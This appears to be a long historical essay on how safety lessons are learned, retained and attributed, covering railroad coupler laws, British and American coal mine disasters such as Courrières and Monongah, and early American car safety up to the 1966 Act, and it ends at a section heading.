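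Many railroads had opposed safety laws because of the cost. Some changed their minds as state rules multiplied, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) says the American Railway Association came to support a federal law to get a single national standard. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. It gave railroads in interstate commerce until January 1, 1898 to fit couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also needed enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen on the roofs. Each violation carried a $100 fine, half what a worker's death usually cost a railroad. A man injured by unlawful equipment could also sue, and the court could no longer rule that he had accepted the risk.

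The ICC extended the deadline twice, to August 1, 1900. The table below combines the International Labour Office's figures for equipment with McDonald's for accidents.

| Year to June | Vehicles with automatic couplers | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 25% | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 27% | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 51% | 0.91 | 29.1 |
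| 1899 | 81% | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 94% | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 97% | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 98% | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 99% | 1.06 | 13.8 |

Railroads fitted about 322,000 vehicles with automatic couplers before the Act, or about 64,000 a year from 1888. They fitted only 87,000 in the first two years after it, probably because a depression had begun in 1893 and the deadline was years away. In the three years to June 1900, they fitted 725,000. At the pace of 1888–93, only about half the fleet would have had automatic couplers by 1900, and about a quarter of couplings would have been automatic on both sides. This estimate is crude, because each conversion made the next one more worthwhile, so voluntary adoption might have sped up. But the rush before the deadline suggests that the law mattered a good deal.

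The effect on safety is harder to measure than official accounts suggest. McChord compared 1893 with 1911 and found that coupling deaths per million vehicles had fallen from 333 to 87. But the largest one-year drop came between 1893 and 1894, when the share of vehicles with automatic couplers rose by only two or three percentage points, too little to explain it. Traffic had slumped, and railroads had laid off many trainmen, probably starting with the least experienced. Any comparison that starts in 1893 therefore overstates the couplers' effect.

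The injury rate between 1899 and 1901 is better evidence. It fell by 60 percent as railroads converted the last fifth of the fleet to automatic couplers. If cars were paired at random, the share of couplings that still needed a man between the cars would have fallen from about 35 percent to 5 percent. Business was growing, which normally makes accidents more common. The rate also stayed low after 1901, when Congress began to require monthly accident reports under oath.

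Deaths fell less than injuries, and in 1904 the death rate was back above its 1899 level. Men still had to go between cars to connect the brake hoses or to deal with couplers that wouldn't close.

Congress and the ICC also had to learn how to write and enforce the rule. The requirement for a "sufficient" number of braked cars was too vague to enforce, so in 1903 Congress required brakes on at least half the cars in each train, and the ICC raised the minimum to 85 percent by 1910. The ICC appointed its first equipment inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. Inspectors found about 312 defective cars in every thousand they examined in 1904, and about 45 in 1911.

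A railroad could install automatic couplers and still leave its brakemen in danger. On August 5, 1900, four days after the Act took full effect, the Southern Pacific ordered a brakeman named Johnson to couple an engine to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that would not lock together. He went between them, and the bumpers crushed his hand so badly that he lost it above the wrist. Two lower courts ruled for the railroad, but in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act required couplers that would couple with each other.

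### What happened to the other causes of death

According to Aldrich, coupling deaths among American trainmen fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand between 1889 and 1901, and deaths from braking (falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions) fell from 3.25 to 2.03. The total death rate fell only from 8.52 to 7.35, so the rate from all other causes must have risen from 3.54 to 4.54.

Aldrich lists the first coupling and braking figures under 1889, but they carry a footnote mark and probably come from 1893. McDonald's series has 310 coupling deaths among 179,636 trainmen in 1893, or 1.73 per thousand, which is exactly Aldrich's rate for 1889. If the braking figure is also from 1893, it makes sense to use that year's death rate from all causes, one in 115.

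| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1893 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All other causes | 3.7 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.7 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

On this basis the death rate from other causes rose by about 0.8 from 1893 to 1901, so the conclusion still holds after the correction. The middle column shows that the rates for every cause fell in the depression, but only the rate for coupling and braking kept falling when business recovered. The railroads had about 209,000 trainmen in 1901. At the 1893 rates, about 450 more of them would have died from coupling and braking that year, and at the 1895 rates about 170 more. The new equipment very likely saved hundreds of lives within a few years, but it did nothing about the collisions, derailments and other accidents that Congress had not yet addressed.

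### Britain

The death rate among British trainmen was 4.26 per thousand in 1889, half the American rate, and it fell to 2.21 by 1901. Aldrich attributes the gap largely to geography and money, since American railroads hauled mostly freight over long distances with little traffic, and they saved on track and signals. Britain also had government inspectors, under the Board of Trade, who investigated accidents and published their findings. The inspectors had urged companies for years to adopt better brakes and signaling, but had little power to compel them.

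That changed after June 12, 1889, when an excursion train full of Sunday-school children stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones ahead. The train's brakes were not automatic and came off when the crew disconnected them, so the rear carriages rolled back down the hill into the next train. About 80 people died. Within three months Parliament had passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which let the Board of Trade require measures the inspectors had recommended before Armagh: automatic brakes on passenger trains, the interlocking of points and signals, and the block system, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of track.

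The Act protected passengers first, so it can explain only part of the improvement among trainmen. Little of the improvement came from coupling. British coupling deaths fell from 0.94 to 0.74 per thousand trainmen between 1889 and 1901, while deaths from all other causes fell from 3.32 to 1.47. In 1897, another law made British employers pay compensation for accidents. The death rate fell by about 5 percent a year before 1895 and 6 percent a year after, but figures from three individual years are too few to separate the effects of these laws.

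By 1901 British coupling was about as safe as American coupling, and Britain had achieved this without automatic couplers. In 1908 a British inspector, Colonel Yorke, gave most of the credit to the shunting pole, which let a man couple goods wagons without stepping between them. The pole did not work on passenger carriages, but a company could give poles to its own men without waiting for any other company.

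The low accident figures then became an argument against doing more. In 1908 the chairman of an official committee asked whether so few accidents could justify the expense and disruption of new couplers. But averages over all railway staff understated the danger to shunters, who joined and sorted the wagons. From 1904 to 1913, work around moving trains killed 2.35 per thousand British shunters each year, while the rate for British miners around 1920 was 0.93. Managers relied on safety rules, but the International Labour Office thought shunters had to break them every day because strict obedience "would practically amount to sabotage".

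Continental Europe had no authority that could set one deadline for all its railway companies and governments. Union congresses demanded automatic couplers from 1905 on, but managers objected to the cost and to the disruption while old and new wagons were both in use. In the 1920s the International Labour Office counted about 225 coupling deaths a year in eleven European countries. Workers in western and central Europe still couple most freight wagons by hand.

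### Making deaths expensive

The Safety Appliance Act required American railroads to buy specific equipment. Congress later tried a more general approach, making accidents cost the companies more. It passed a law to do this in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908. President Theodore Roosevelt asked for new legislation later that month in his *Message to Congress on Worker's Compensation* (1908). That spring Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which sharply limited the defenses that railroads in interstate commerce could use in court. Aldrich estimates that a death that had once cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost $2,000. At those rates, the deaths of about 3,600 railroad employees in 1911 would have cost the railroads about $7 million, up from $0.7 million.

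Other industries soon faced a similar change. New York passed a workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states did so between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws, an injured worker received a fixed payment without having to prove that his employer was negligent. Many employers liked the system because it made their costs predictable.

Aldrich credits these laws with starting the long decline in American work accidents. Large companies set up safety departments, put guards on machines and began looking for hazards before anyone got hurt. In 1913 they founded the National Safety Council to share information. Deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39. On the railroads, the share of employees killed each year barely changed between 1902 (0.23 percent) and 1910 (0.22 percent), then fell to 0.10 percent in 1923 and 0.05 percent in 1931.

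Those railroad figures come from *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a 1978 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which gives most of the credit to the safety laws passed from 1893 onward, such as limits on working hours and inspections of locomotive boilers. Aldrich thinks the laws after 1893 did little in total, because each dealt with a fairly minor risk. The timing slightly favors Aldrich, since the death rate barely changed between 1902 and 1910, while Congress was passing most of these laws. But several took effect only around 1908–11, at almost the same time as the new liability rules.

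Technology and the labor market also helped, as Aldrich acknowledges. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new, and factories replaced dangerous belts and shafts with electric motors. Railroads were replacing wooden passenger cars with steel ones, which protected people better in a wreck. The 1931 rate was also low partly because of the Depression, when railroads had less traffic and hired few new men.

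The best support for Aldrich's view comes from small firms, which were less successful in reducing their risks than large firms. Small firms paid much the same insurance premium however many accidents they had, so compensation gave them little reason to prevent accidents. Large firms were under the same law but had more to gain financially from safety, so the difference in results fits the premise that motive matters. This evidence is suggestive at most, because small firms differ from large ones in many other ways.

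Liability also gave companies a reason to hide what they knew, a drawback that Aldrich's account leaves out. McChord complained that railroad officials withheld essential facts from their accident reports for fear of lawsuits. In 1910 Congress therefore let the ICC investigate accidents itself. McChord also thought that many safety rules existed to protect the company in court. After one head-on collision, a trainmaster testified that crews habitually ignored a braking rule and that he had always known it.

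### Automatic train control

Collisions and derailments killed 4,163 people between 1907 and 1911. Most of the collisions that ICC inspectors investigated after 1911 happened because someone misread, forgot or ignored an order or a signal. McChord found the same causes in the reports year after year, even though railroads could learn from each other's wrecks.

Subways and elevated lines had already used devices that stopped a train automatically if it passed a danger signal. In 1906 Congress told the ICC to find out whether these devices would work on ordinary railroads. The ICC's experts tested several over nearly five years and reported in December 1911 that some types would quickly become good enough if railroads put them into use. They also wrote that automatic stops were "necessary to the safety of trains" in many situations. The ICC later ordered some railroads to install them on certain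 lines, but most of the network did not have them.

The modern version is positive train control, which uses radio, satellite positioning and computers to stop a train before it passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, began recommending automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train whose engineer had been texting ran a red signal in the Los Angeles suburb of Chatsworth and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

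The railroads had a serious argument for waiting, since the Federal Railroad Administration itself estimated that the system would cost roughly twenty times the value of its safety benefits. The case for installing it was therefore much weaker than the case for couplers, which paid for themselves once everyone had them. Trains run on other companies' tracks, so every locomotive had to work with every system, and compatibility was again a problem. Congress extended the deadline to 2018 and gave two more years to railroads that had made enough progress. In May 2015 eight people died in Philadelphia when a passenger train took a curve at more than twice the speed limit on a stretch where the system was not yet working. The railroads finished installing it in December 2020.

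## Whether lessons last and spread: coal mines

Coal mining is a hard test of the retention premise because miners have to repeat much of their safety work on every shift, such as propping the roof, testing the air for gas and dealing with dust. Automatic couplers, by contrast, worked without anyone having to remember why the railroad had fitted them. Mine owners also dig deeper as they use up the easy coal, so the danger can grow while people are still learning about it.

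### Britain and America, 1890–1904

Aldrich compares deaths per thousand workers in American and British coal mines. Most American coal was bituminous, or soft, and anthracite is a harder coal.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 1890–94 | 1900–04 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bituminous | 2.52 | 3.53 | +40% |
| American anthracite | 3.29 | 3.13 | −5% |
| Britain | 1.61 | 1.28 | −20% |

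Americans had been mining soft coal for decades, and the work was getting more dangerous. The depression that began in 1893 may have lowered the earlier figure, as it lowered accident rates on the railroads. But the anthracite mines went through the same depression, and their rate didn't rise afterwards.

Aldrich explains the gap mainly by the price of coal. British coal lay deep and was expensive, so owners took out nearly all of it and packed waste rock into the space to hold up the roof. The men worked close together, which made them easy to supervise, and they needed little blasting. American coal was cheap and near the surface, so owners left pillars of it standing to support the roof. Miners worked in separate rooms between the pillars, where a foreman rarely saw them, and they blasted a great deal. Most were paid by the ton, so they earned nothing for time spent setting props.

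*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) explains that under this system, as a miner cut coal away, the weight on the remaining coal increased and made it easier to dig. A room was therefore most profitable when its roof was closest to falling. Skilled miners learned to judge from the sounds of the roof how much longer they could stay, so they used some of their experience to get more coal rather than to make the work safer.

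Most of Europe did better. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, find that death rates fell by 50 to 75 percent over the half-century in every major coal country except Prussia, while output grew sevenfold. Prussia's rate rose by two thirds up to 1870 and did not begin to fall until the 1880s. They attribute most of the decline elsewhere to better lamps, fans, ropes and lifts. British death rates had fallen by more than half by 1872, when effective inspection began. In France and Prussia, more ventilating fans were associated with fewer deaths from gas explosions, though closer German inspection was also associated with fewer deaths from roof falls.

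European engineers published trials of each other's equipment, and good designs spread between countries. The Guibal fan was developed in Belgium, but by the late 1870s England had an estimated 180 of them, compared with 85 in Belgium, 60 in France and 30 in Germany. American owners could have read many of the same reports in English, so the gap between the two countries seems to come more from a difference in costs than in knowledge.

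### The Davy lamp

Firedamp, which is mostly methane, seeps out of coal and can explode when it meets a flame. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, in north-east England, killed 92 men and boys. A local society asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. In late 1815 he found that a flame surrounded by fine wire gauze would not ignite gas outside it, because the gauze cools the burning gas as it passes through. George Stephenson, then a colliery engineer, independently developed a safety lamp at about the same time.

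Some historians think the lamp did not make miners safer. Edwards writes in *The Miners' Safety Lamp* that explosions increased after its introduction because owners reopened dangerous pits, kept working gassy seams and put off installing equipment to extract the gas. James (2015) agrees in *Safety Underground* that the lamp opened up deeper seams with more gas. But he reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east fell as steeply after 1815 as they had risen before, and then continued to fall gradually.

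Both accounts could be true, since explosions can become more common while deaths per ton fall. Neither is strong evidence. Edwards gives no rates, and James gives deaths per ton, which, as in Slovic's example, may not reflect each miner's own risk. Part of the drop in James's rate may also be regression to the mean after some terrible years. Deaths per miner would be better evidence, but neither account gives them. There is good reason to believe that owners used the lamp partly to reach more dangerous coal. The further claim that deaths therefore did not fall has much less support, and the only rate given is evidence against it.

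The lamp also became less suitable as mines changed. Davy had designed it for still air, and it was unsafe in a strong current. When owners installed fans to clear the gas, the moving air could put the lamps out. A miner then had to walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop or risk relighting his lamp where he stood. In 1851, Belgium required a lamp that could withstand a slight breeze. Yet in 1868, according to Murray and Silvestre, 60 percent of the safety lamps in British mines were still Davy lamps.

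### Coal dust and Courrières

Coal dust, like gas, could explode in a mine. Murray and Silvestre (2021), in *How Does It Explode?*, trace a century of argument about it. After an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 people in 1844, the British government sent the scientist Michael Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell to investigate. They found crusts of half-burned dust on the timbers and concluded that gas had started the explosion and burning dust had spread it. Their report also recommended expensive measures to draw off gas. According to James, it reached the House of Commons on the day of a bitter debate about another subject and was forgotten. Mining researchers ignored the finding about dust for about thirty years.

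William Galloway, a mine inspector, revived the idea in the 1870s and came to believe that dust could explode with no gas present. The chemist Frederick Abel objected that, if so, every colliery would have blown up long ago. But dust explodes only when it is dry, hangs in the air and meets a strong enough flame, so a dusty mine can operate for years without an explosion. Men at Altofts in Yorkshire had carried open flames for twenty years without one. Then, in 1886, a blasting shot set off an explosion that killed 22 of them. The explosion stopped where the watered roadways began. Abel had changed his mind by 1890.

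Small laboratory tests often failed to make coal dust explode, so other countries built test galleries closer to the size of a real mine. In Prussia, researchers found that the more dust they laid along the floor, the farther the flame from a shot traveled. Austrian researchers tested dust from dozens of mines, and a 300-gram explosive charge ignited every type.

In France, by contrast, the engineers Ernest Mallard and Henry Le Chatelier, who both sat on the national firedamp commission, decided in 1882 that dust was not the main danger. They reviewed 39 accidents that others had blamed on dust and concluded that it had not caused any important one. Safety lamps of the time could not detect gas below a concentration of 2 percent, so wherever miners had found no gas, Mallard and Le Chatelier could answer that there had been too little to detect, and no accident report could prove them wrong.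 Over the next two decades, the main French mining journal published 38 articles on firedamp and four on dust. In 1890 an explosion killed 44 men in a mine with no known gas. The investigating engineer blamed dust, and Le Chatelier replied that dust never caused explosions by itself.

The French had some reason to be confident, because their measures against gas were working. Firedamp explosions killed 42 French miners in 1885 and about a quarter as many per year by the end of the century. Then, on March 10, 1906, an explosion at Courrières in northern France killed about 1,100 people, as many as firedamp would have killed in roughly 100 years at the recent rate.

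Courrières had so little gas that its managers allowed open lamps. Miners blasted with a powerful explosive that the government had approved after tests designed to prevent gas explosions. The pits were connected underground, and the explosion ran through 110 kilometers of tunnels, leaving crusts of burned dust on the timbers, as at Haswell 62 years earlier. Within months, French mine owners had turned a small test pit nearby into a full research station, which began by testing dust from mines across the country. Le Chatelier continued to call the cause uncertain.

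This is the worst failure to retain a lesson in the history of mining. The main finding was six decades old, and neighboring countries had confirmed it on a large scale more than fifteen years before the disaster. It is also evidence against lessons carrying over from one hazard to another. French engineers learned a great deal from frequent gas explosions, and their success made them less worried about a rarer and much larger kind. Some of the improvements added to the danger, since stronger ventilation and coal-cutting machines filled dry mines with more dust.

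### American laws and American disasters

American mines had their deadliest decade from 1900 to 1909. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker's *Underground Coal Mine Disasters 1900–2010* counts 133 disasters (accidents that killed at least five people) and 3,660 deaths in those years. In December 1907 alone, five explosions killed 703 miners, 362 of them at Monongah in West Virginia. The table shows what Congress did after that month and after later disasters. The table's 1940 figure comes from Aldrich.

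| Disaster | Deaths | Law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five explosions, December 1907 | 703 | 1910 | Created the Bureau of Mines to do research, with no power to regulate |
| Six explosions, 1940 | 276 | 1941 | Let federal inspectors enter mines |
| Centralia, 1947 | 111 | 1947 | Authorized a safety code for one year, without enforcement |
| Orient No. 2, 1951 | 119 | 1952 | Required annual inspections, with limited enforcement, but exempted small mines |
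| Farmington, 1968 | 78 | 1969 | Required four inspections a year underground and set fines and criminal penalties |
| Scotia, 1976 | 26 | 1977 | Moved enforcement to the Department of Labor and strengthened training |
| Sago, Alma and Darby, 2006 | 19 | 2006 | Required more breathing devices, tracking and refuges |

More than sixty years passed between the Monongah disaster and a law with serious penalties. Long quiet periods probably contributed to the delay. After an explosion killed 195 miners in 1928, the next major disaster didn't come for twelve years. By the 1960s, many safety specialists thought the age of great explosions was over, but then the Farmington mine exploded with 99 men underground.

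The lesson about dust spread slowly in America too, where many engineers doubted it well into the twentieth century. In 1913 an overcharged shot in a dusty part of a New Mexico mine set off an explosion that killed 263 people. One likely cause of the explosion at Centralia, 41 years after Courrières, was a shot that miners had sealed into its hole with coal dust.

### Explosions and everyday deaths

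Disasters led to the laws but caused only a small share of the deaths. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker count 11,615 deaths from 1900 to 2008 in underground coal disasters, meaning accidents that killed at least five people. About 90 percent of those deaths came from explosions. Gowrisankaran and colleagues put all deaths in American coal mines since 1900 at more than 100,000, so disasters account for at most about 12 percent. Most of the other victims died one or two at a time, when a roof fell or a coal car hit them. Falls of roof and coal account for only 92 of the disaster deaths, because a fall rarely kills five miners at once.

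Between the world wars, explosions in American coal mines declined, which Aldrich credits to methods the Bureau of Mines had developed. Other underground accidents declined only modestly. This makes sense, because every mine can buy an explosive that a laboratory has tested once, but someone has to prop up the roof in each working place, day after day. Workers' compensation also did less to improve safety in coal mining than in steel or railroads, because many coal companies were small.

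Everyday deaths could be reduced, though. In Belgium, deaths from roof and wall collapses fell from about 1 per thousand workers a year in the 1860s to about half that in the 1890s.

### Did the American laws work?

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tested whether the coal-mining death rate shifted when new laws were introduced. They found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 both significantly reduced it.

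The result for 1969 is believable, because the Act brought frequent inspections and real penalties, and inspectors could look for bad roofs as well as gas. The result for 1941 is more surprising, because that law let inspectors in but gave them little power to make owners act. Publicity may have been enough to shame some owners, but 1940 was an exceptionally bad year, so a fall was likely anyway. The country was also about to enter a war, which changed the industry in many ways that would be hard to separate from the law's effects using this method.

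The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that there is no reliable evidence that the 1977 Act made mines safer. This is consistent with Lewis-Beck and Alford, because the 1977 enforcement rules were similar to those of 1969, so there was less reason to expect a second drop. Gowrisankaran and colleagues likewise found no measurable fall in severe accidents after the 2006 law, but Congress had written much of that law to help miners survive an accident, not to prevent one. The 1969 Act probably saved lives, but how many is uncertain because the industry was also moving from underground to strip mining.

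### How long a lesson lasts at one mine

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen 2009) provides the best direct evidence on forgetting. It studied 20,864 American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, a period with 938 fatal accidents in the data. According to a summary by BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident reduced a mine's chance of having another by about 85 percent for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent, and only for a year.

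Madsen suggests that people forget how dangerous mining is because an average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, and that memories of accidents are lost when employees leave. About 37 percent of mine employees left each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, 40 percent of the employees present at an accident would remain after two years and 10 percent after five, which fits the timing of the forgetting well. New employees tend to leave first, though, so the true shares were probably higher.

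At other mines, the chance of a fatal accident fell by only about 2.5 to 3 percent, but that reduction applies to thousands of mines. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so it would prevent about one of them annually. At a mine of average risk, an 85 percent reduction for two years prevents less than one hundredth of an accident. Mines that have fatal accidents are probably larger and riskier than average, so their own gain would be greater. Most of the benefit therefore comes from lessons that spread to other mines, even though the effect at each mine is small.

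Learning is not the only possible explanation for Madsen's results.

- *Enforcement.* Inspectors visit a mine more often after a death. If they later return to their normal schedule, the accident rate could fall and rise again without anyone remembering or forgetting anything. Madsen himself thinks that tighter regulation explains why the effect at other mines grew stronger after three or four years.
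- *Closures.* A mine that shuts some of its workings after an accident has fewer people at risk. Unless the comparison allows for hours worked, this would look like learning.
- *Chance.* A mine may have its accident during an unusually dangerous spell and then return to normal. This could explain the early drop, but not why the danger came back.

The 85 percent estimate may also depend on very few events. At average risk, 938 fatal accidents would be followed by only seven or eight repeats within two years, even if nobody learned anything. That number would be higher if the mines were riskier than average, but the exact percentage is still less reliable than the general pattern.

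Gowrisankaran and colleagues followed underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and found a weaker effect. In the year after a death at a mine, inspections rose by 31 percent. Less severe accidents fell by 14 percent in the second year, but severe accidents and deaths did not fall significantly. These results are hard to reconcile with a drop of 85 percent. But only 295 people died in all underground coal mines during the period, so the study could have missed a real effect. The findings also make enforcement a less convincing explanation for Madsen's result, since a large increase in inspections had no clear effect on the worst accidents.

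### What changes after a disaster nearby

The same study mainly concerns five disasters, from a 2001 explosion in Alabama that killed 13 people to a 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia that killed 29. Gowrisankaran and colleagues left out the disaster mines and compared other mines in the same state with mines elsewhere.

In the second year after a disaster, those neighboring mines produced 11 percent less coal per hour of work. Less severe accidents fell by 18 percent, and the death rate fell by 80 percent. The paper advises caution about the fall in the death rate, because the rate had also been significantly low in three of the eight quarters before the disasters, when the disasters could not have caused it. The 18 percent fall in less severe accidents is more reliable.

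Inspections at these mines didn't increase, and the mines were no more likely to close, so neither explains the change. The number of mining managers in the state rose by more than 40 percent, which suggests that companies were paying for more supervision. The companies seem to have already known how to make their mines safer. They did it when a disaster nearby made another accident look more costly, and they accepted lower output.

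Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no long-run effect on accidents, although productivity may have stayed lower. The short-run improvement also weakened with distance and was much less clear at 400 kilometers. But because they compared places with one another, they would have missed any lesson that the whole country learned at once.

Cost may be one reason for relaxing. By one estimate, the lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the deaths and injuries avoided, valuing a life at $6.5 million. But the estimate leaves out the mines that had the disasters, where 68 of the period's 295 deaths occurred. It therefore includes little or none of the benefit of preventing another disaster, which was presumably the managers' main worry.

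Both studies suggest that what fades is mostly attention and willingness to pay, not technical knowledge. Madsen, too, thinks a death prompts other miners to follow existing safety procedures more carefully.

But some practical knowledge does disappear. In *Knowledge management and transfer for mine emergency response* (2006), Vaught, Mallett and colleagues warned that American coal companies were losing the people who knew how to handle a fire or an explosion. The workforce had shrunk from 221,000 in 1977 to about 75,000, with few young recruits. Because there were fewer disasters, fewer people had ever dealt with one. A mine rescue veteran predicted that within 10 to 15 years only a handful of people would have any experience. The researchers interviewed 30 veterans so that trainers could use their stories, which is a sensible way to preserve what they had learned.

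### American mines today

American coal mining has become far safer. In 2012 it killed about 18 people per 100,000 full-time workers, down about 95 percent from 353 per 100,000 in the soft-coal mines of 1900–04. Deaths are now rare enough that a single one is state news. *Kanawha County Coal Mine Fatality Is First In 6 Months* (Douglas, 2026) reported a death in West Virginia in October 2026. *Truck driver's death in Harlan County is Kentucky's 2nd coal mining fatality* (Tate, 2026) reported that a death the next month was the second in Kentucky coal mining that year.

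Everyday hazards still kill miners. Myers, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Powered Haulage Fatalities in Appalachian Coal Mines*, count 28 deaths in all American mining, not only coal, between January 1 and December 2, 2024. Four of them involved vehicles or other hauling equipment in Appalachian coal mines. One victim was walking to her truck when a loader's bucket struck her.

Accident rates also leave out miners who die slowly from breathing dust. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report from groups that campaign for miners, cites federal findings from August 2026 that 32 percent of veteran underground miners in central Appalachia have black lung disease. This is the highest rate since 1978 and more than 60 percent above the figure published in 2018. As thick seams run out, miners cut through more rock to reach the coal, and silica in the rock makes the dust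 more harmful. The government issued a rule in 2024 to limit miners' exposure to silica, but Perkins and colleagues say the government has not enforced it.

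## Where the cause is looked for: automobiles

French mining engineers spent two decades guarding against gas while coal dust was the larger danger. People working on American car safety made a similar error for longer. Police, safety groups and car makers asked what had caused each crash, and usually concluded that the driver had made a mistake. Few people asked what had caused the injuries. A driver may crash because he glanced away from the road, but die because the steering column hit his chest. Attribution, the premise that people look for the cause in the right place, therefore requires asking both questions.

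### Blaming the driver

Motor vehicles killed about 4,200 Americans in 1913, when the country had only 1.3 million of them, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. States and cities responded mainly by trying to control drivers and improve roads. Massachusetts and Missouri had introduced driver's licenses in 1903, though many states later issued them without a test. Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914. In 1924 Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover called a national conference that led to a model traffic code for the states. Engineers straightened curves and separated opposing lanes, and high schools began to teach driving in the 1930s.

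Car makers made some useful changes too, such as brakes on all four wheels and laminated windshields, which crack without flying apart. But *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, concludes that safety work before the 1960s dealt with the road and the driver while cars grew bigger, faster and more powerful.

The approach lowered the death rate. By the federal count, deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 21.0 in 1923 to 5.7 in 1957. Evidently a country can make driving much safer while overlooking a major cause of death.

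Drivers were easy to blame because almost every crash involves a driver's mistake, and police looked for traffic violations. Most fatal crashes killed only one or two people, so they rarely got the kind of investigation a train wreck did. A policeman who saw one dead driver had no way of knowing that the same type of rigid steering column had killed thousands of others.

Car makers also had little reason to correct him. The lawyer Ralph Nader later argued that the car and insurance industries paid for safety groups and their slogans because this was cheaper than building safer cars. In 1956 Ford advertised a package of safety features called "Lifeguard Design". The model sold poorly, and the industry stopped using safety in its advertising. People choose a car for many reasons, so the poor sales were weak evidence that buyers didn't care about safety, but that conclusion suited companies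 that preferred to spend their money on style.

### The second collision

When a car hits a wall, the people inside keep moving at the car's original speed until they hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windshield. Safety researchers call this the second collision, and it causes many of the injuries.

Hugh DeHaven began to think about the problem in 1917, when he fell about 500 feet after a mid-air collision while training as a pilot. He survived, but the buckle of his safety belt injured him badly. Nader recounts in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* how DeHaven then began to connect other pilots' head injuries with hard structures in their cockpits. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, usually because they had landed on something that gave way.

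A person who stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* decelerates at an average of *v*²/2*d*. Suppose a driver's mistake sends a car into a wall at 30 miles per hour, and its front end crumples by two feet. An occupant whose belt holds him to the seat stops over roughly the same two feet, at about 15 times the acceleration due to gravity (15 g). In the same crash, an unbelted occupant who hits a hard dashboard may stop in two inches, at about 180 g.

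John Stapp, an Air Force physician, tested how much deceleration a body could stand, often on himself. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled that stopped from 632 miles per hour in 1.4 seconds, and survived a peak of more than 40 g. He was a fit man in a full harness, so his result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary motorists, but it showed that a person could survive far more than 15 g. Stapp also noticed that the Air Force was losing more people in car crashes than in plane crashes. From 1955 he invited car engineers to conferences on the subject.

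In 1953 DeHaven started a project that collected police and medical reports on people injured in cars. The reports showed that occupants were much more likely to die if a door burst open and they fell out. Manufacturers began to strengthen door locks before any law required it. This was ordinary learning from deployment. Americans had been having such crashes for decades but learned little about the second collision until someone recorded what each victim had hit.

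### Nader and the 1966 Act

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. As governor of Connecticut, he had ordered the speeding crackdown of 1955, which treated road deaths as a problem of driver behavior. The hearings gave a platform to people who blamed the car.

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. It attacked the phrase "the nut behind the wheel", which safety campaigners often used for drivers. Nader told the senators that a car should protect people even when someone was drunk or looking out of the window, because engineers could change every new car but nobody could make every driver behave perfectly. He also cited federal researchers who had found that most crashes involved normally responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

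The book's general argument has held up better than its best-known example, the Chevrolet Corvair. Nader wrote that the car tended to go out of control, but federal tests published in 1972 found that it handled about as well as similar cars of its time. The case for padded dashboards and seat belts did not depend on his claim about the Corvair.

Steamboat and mine laws usually followed a disaster, but no single car crash was big enough to move Congress, and it took a scandal to do so. General Motors had hired private detectives to look for damaging facts about Nader, and they followed him into a Senate office building. When Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about this, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The company's president apologized at a televised hearing in March 1966. That summer the Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act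 by 76 votes to 0.

When President Lyndon Johnson signed it on September 9, he said the country still didn't know for certain whether more accidents came from faulty brakes, soft road shoulders, drunk drivers or deer. By then cars had killed more than 1.6 million Americans, according to the Center for Auto Safety (2016), a campaign group.

The first federal standards, which took effect in 1968, required seat belts, padded instrument panels, brakes with a backup circuit, and steering columns that collapse when the driver hits them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets the standards.

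### Death rates and the choice of years

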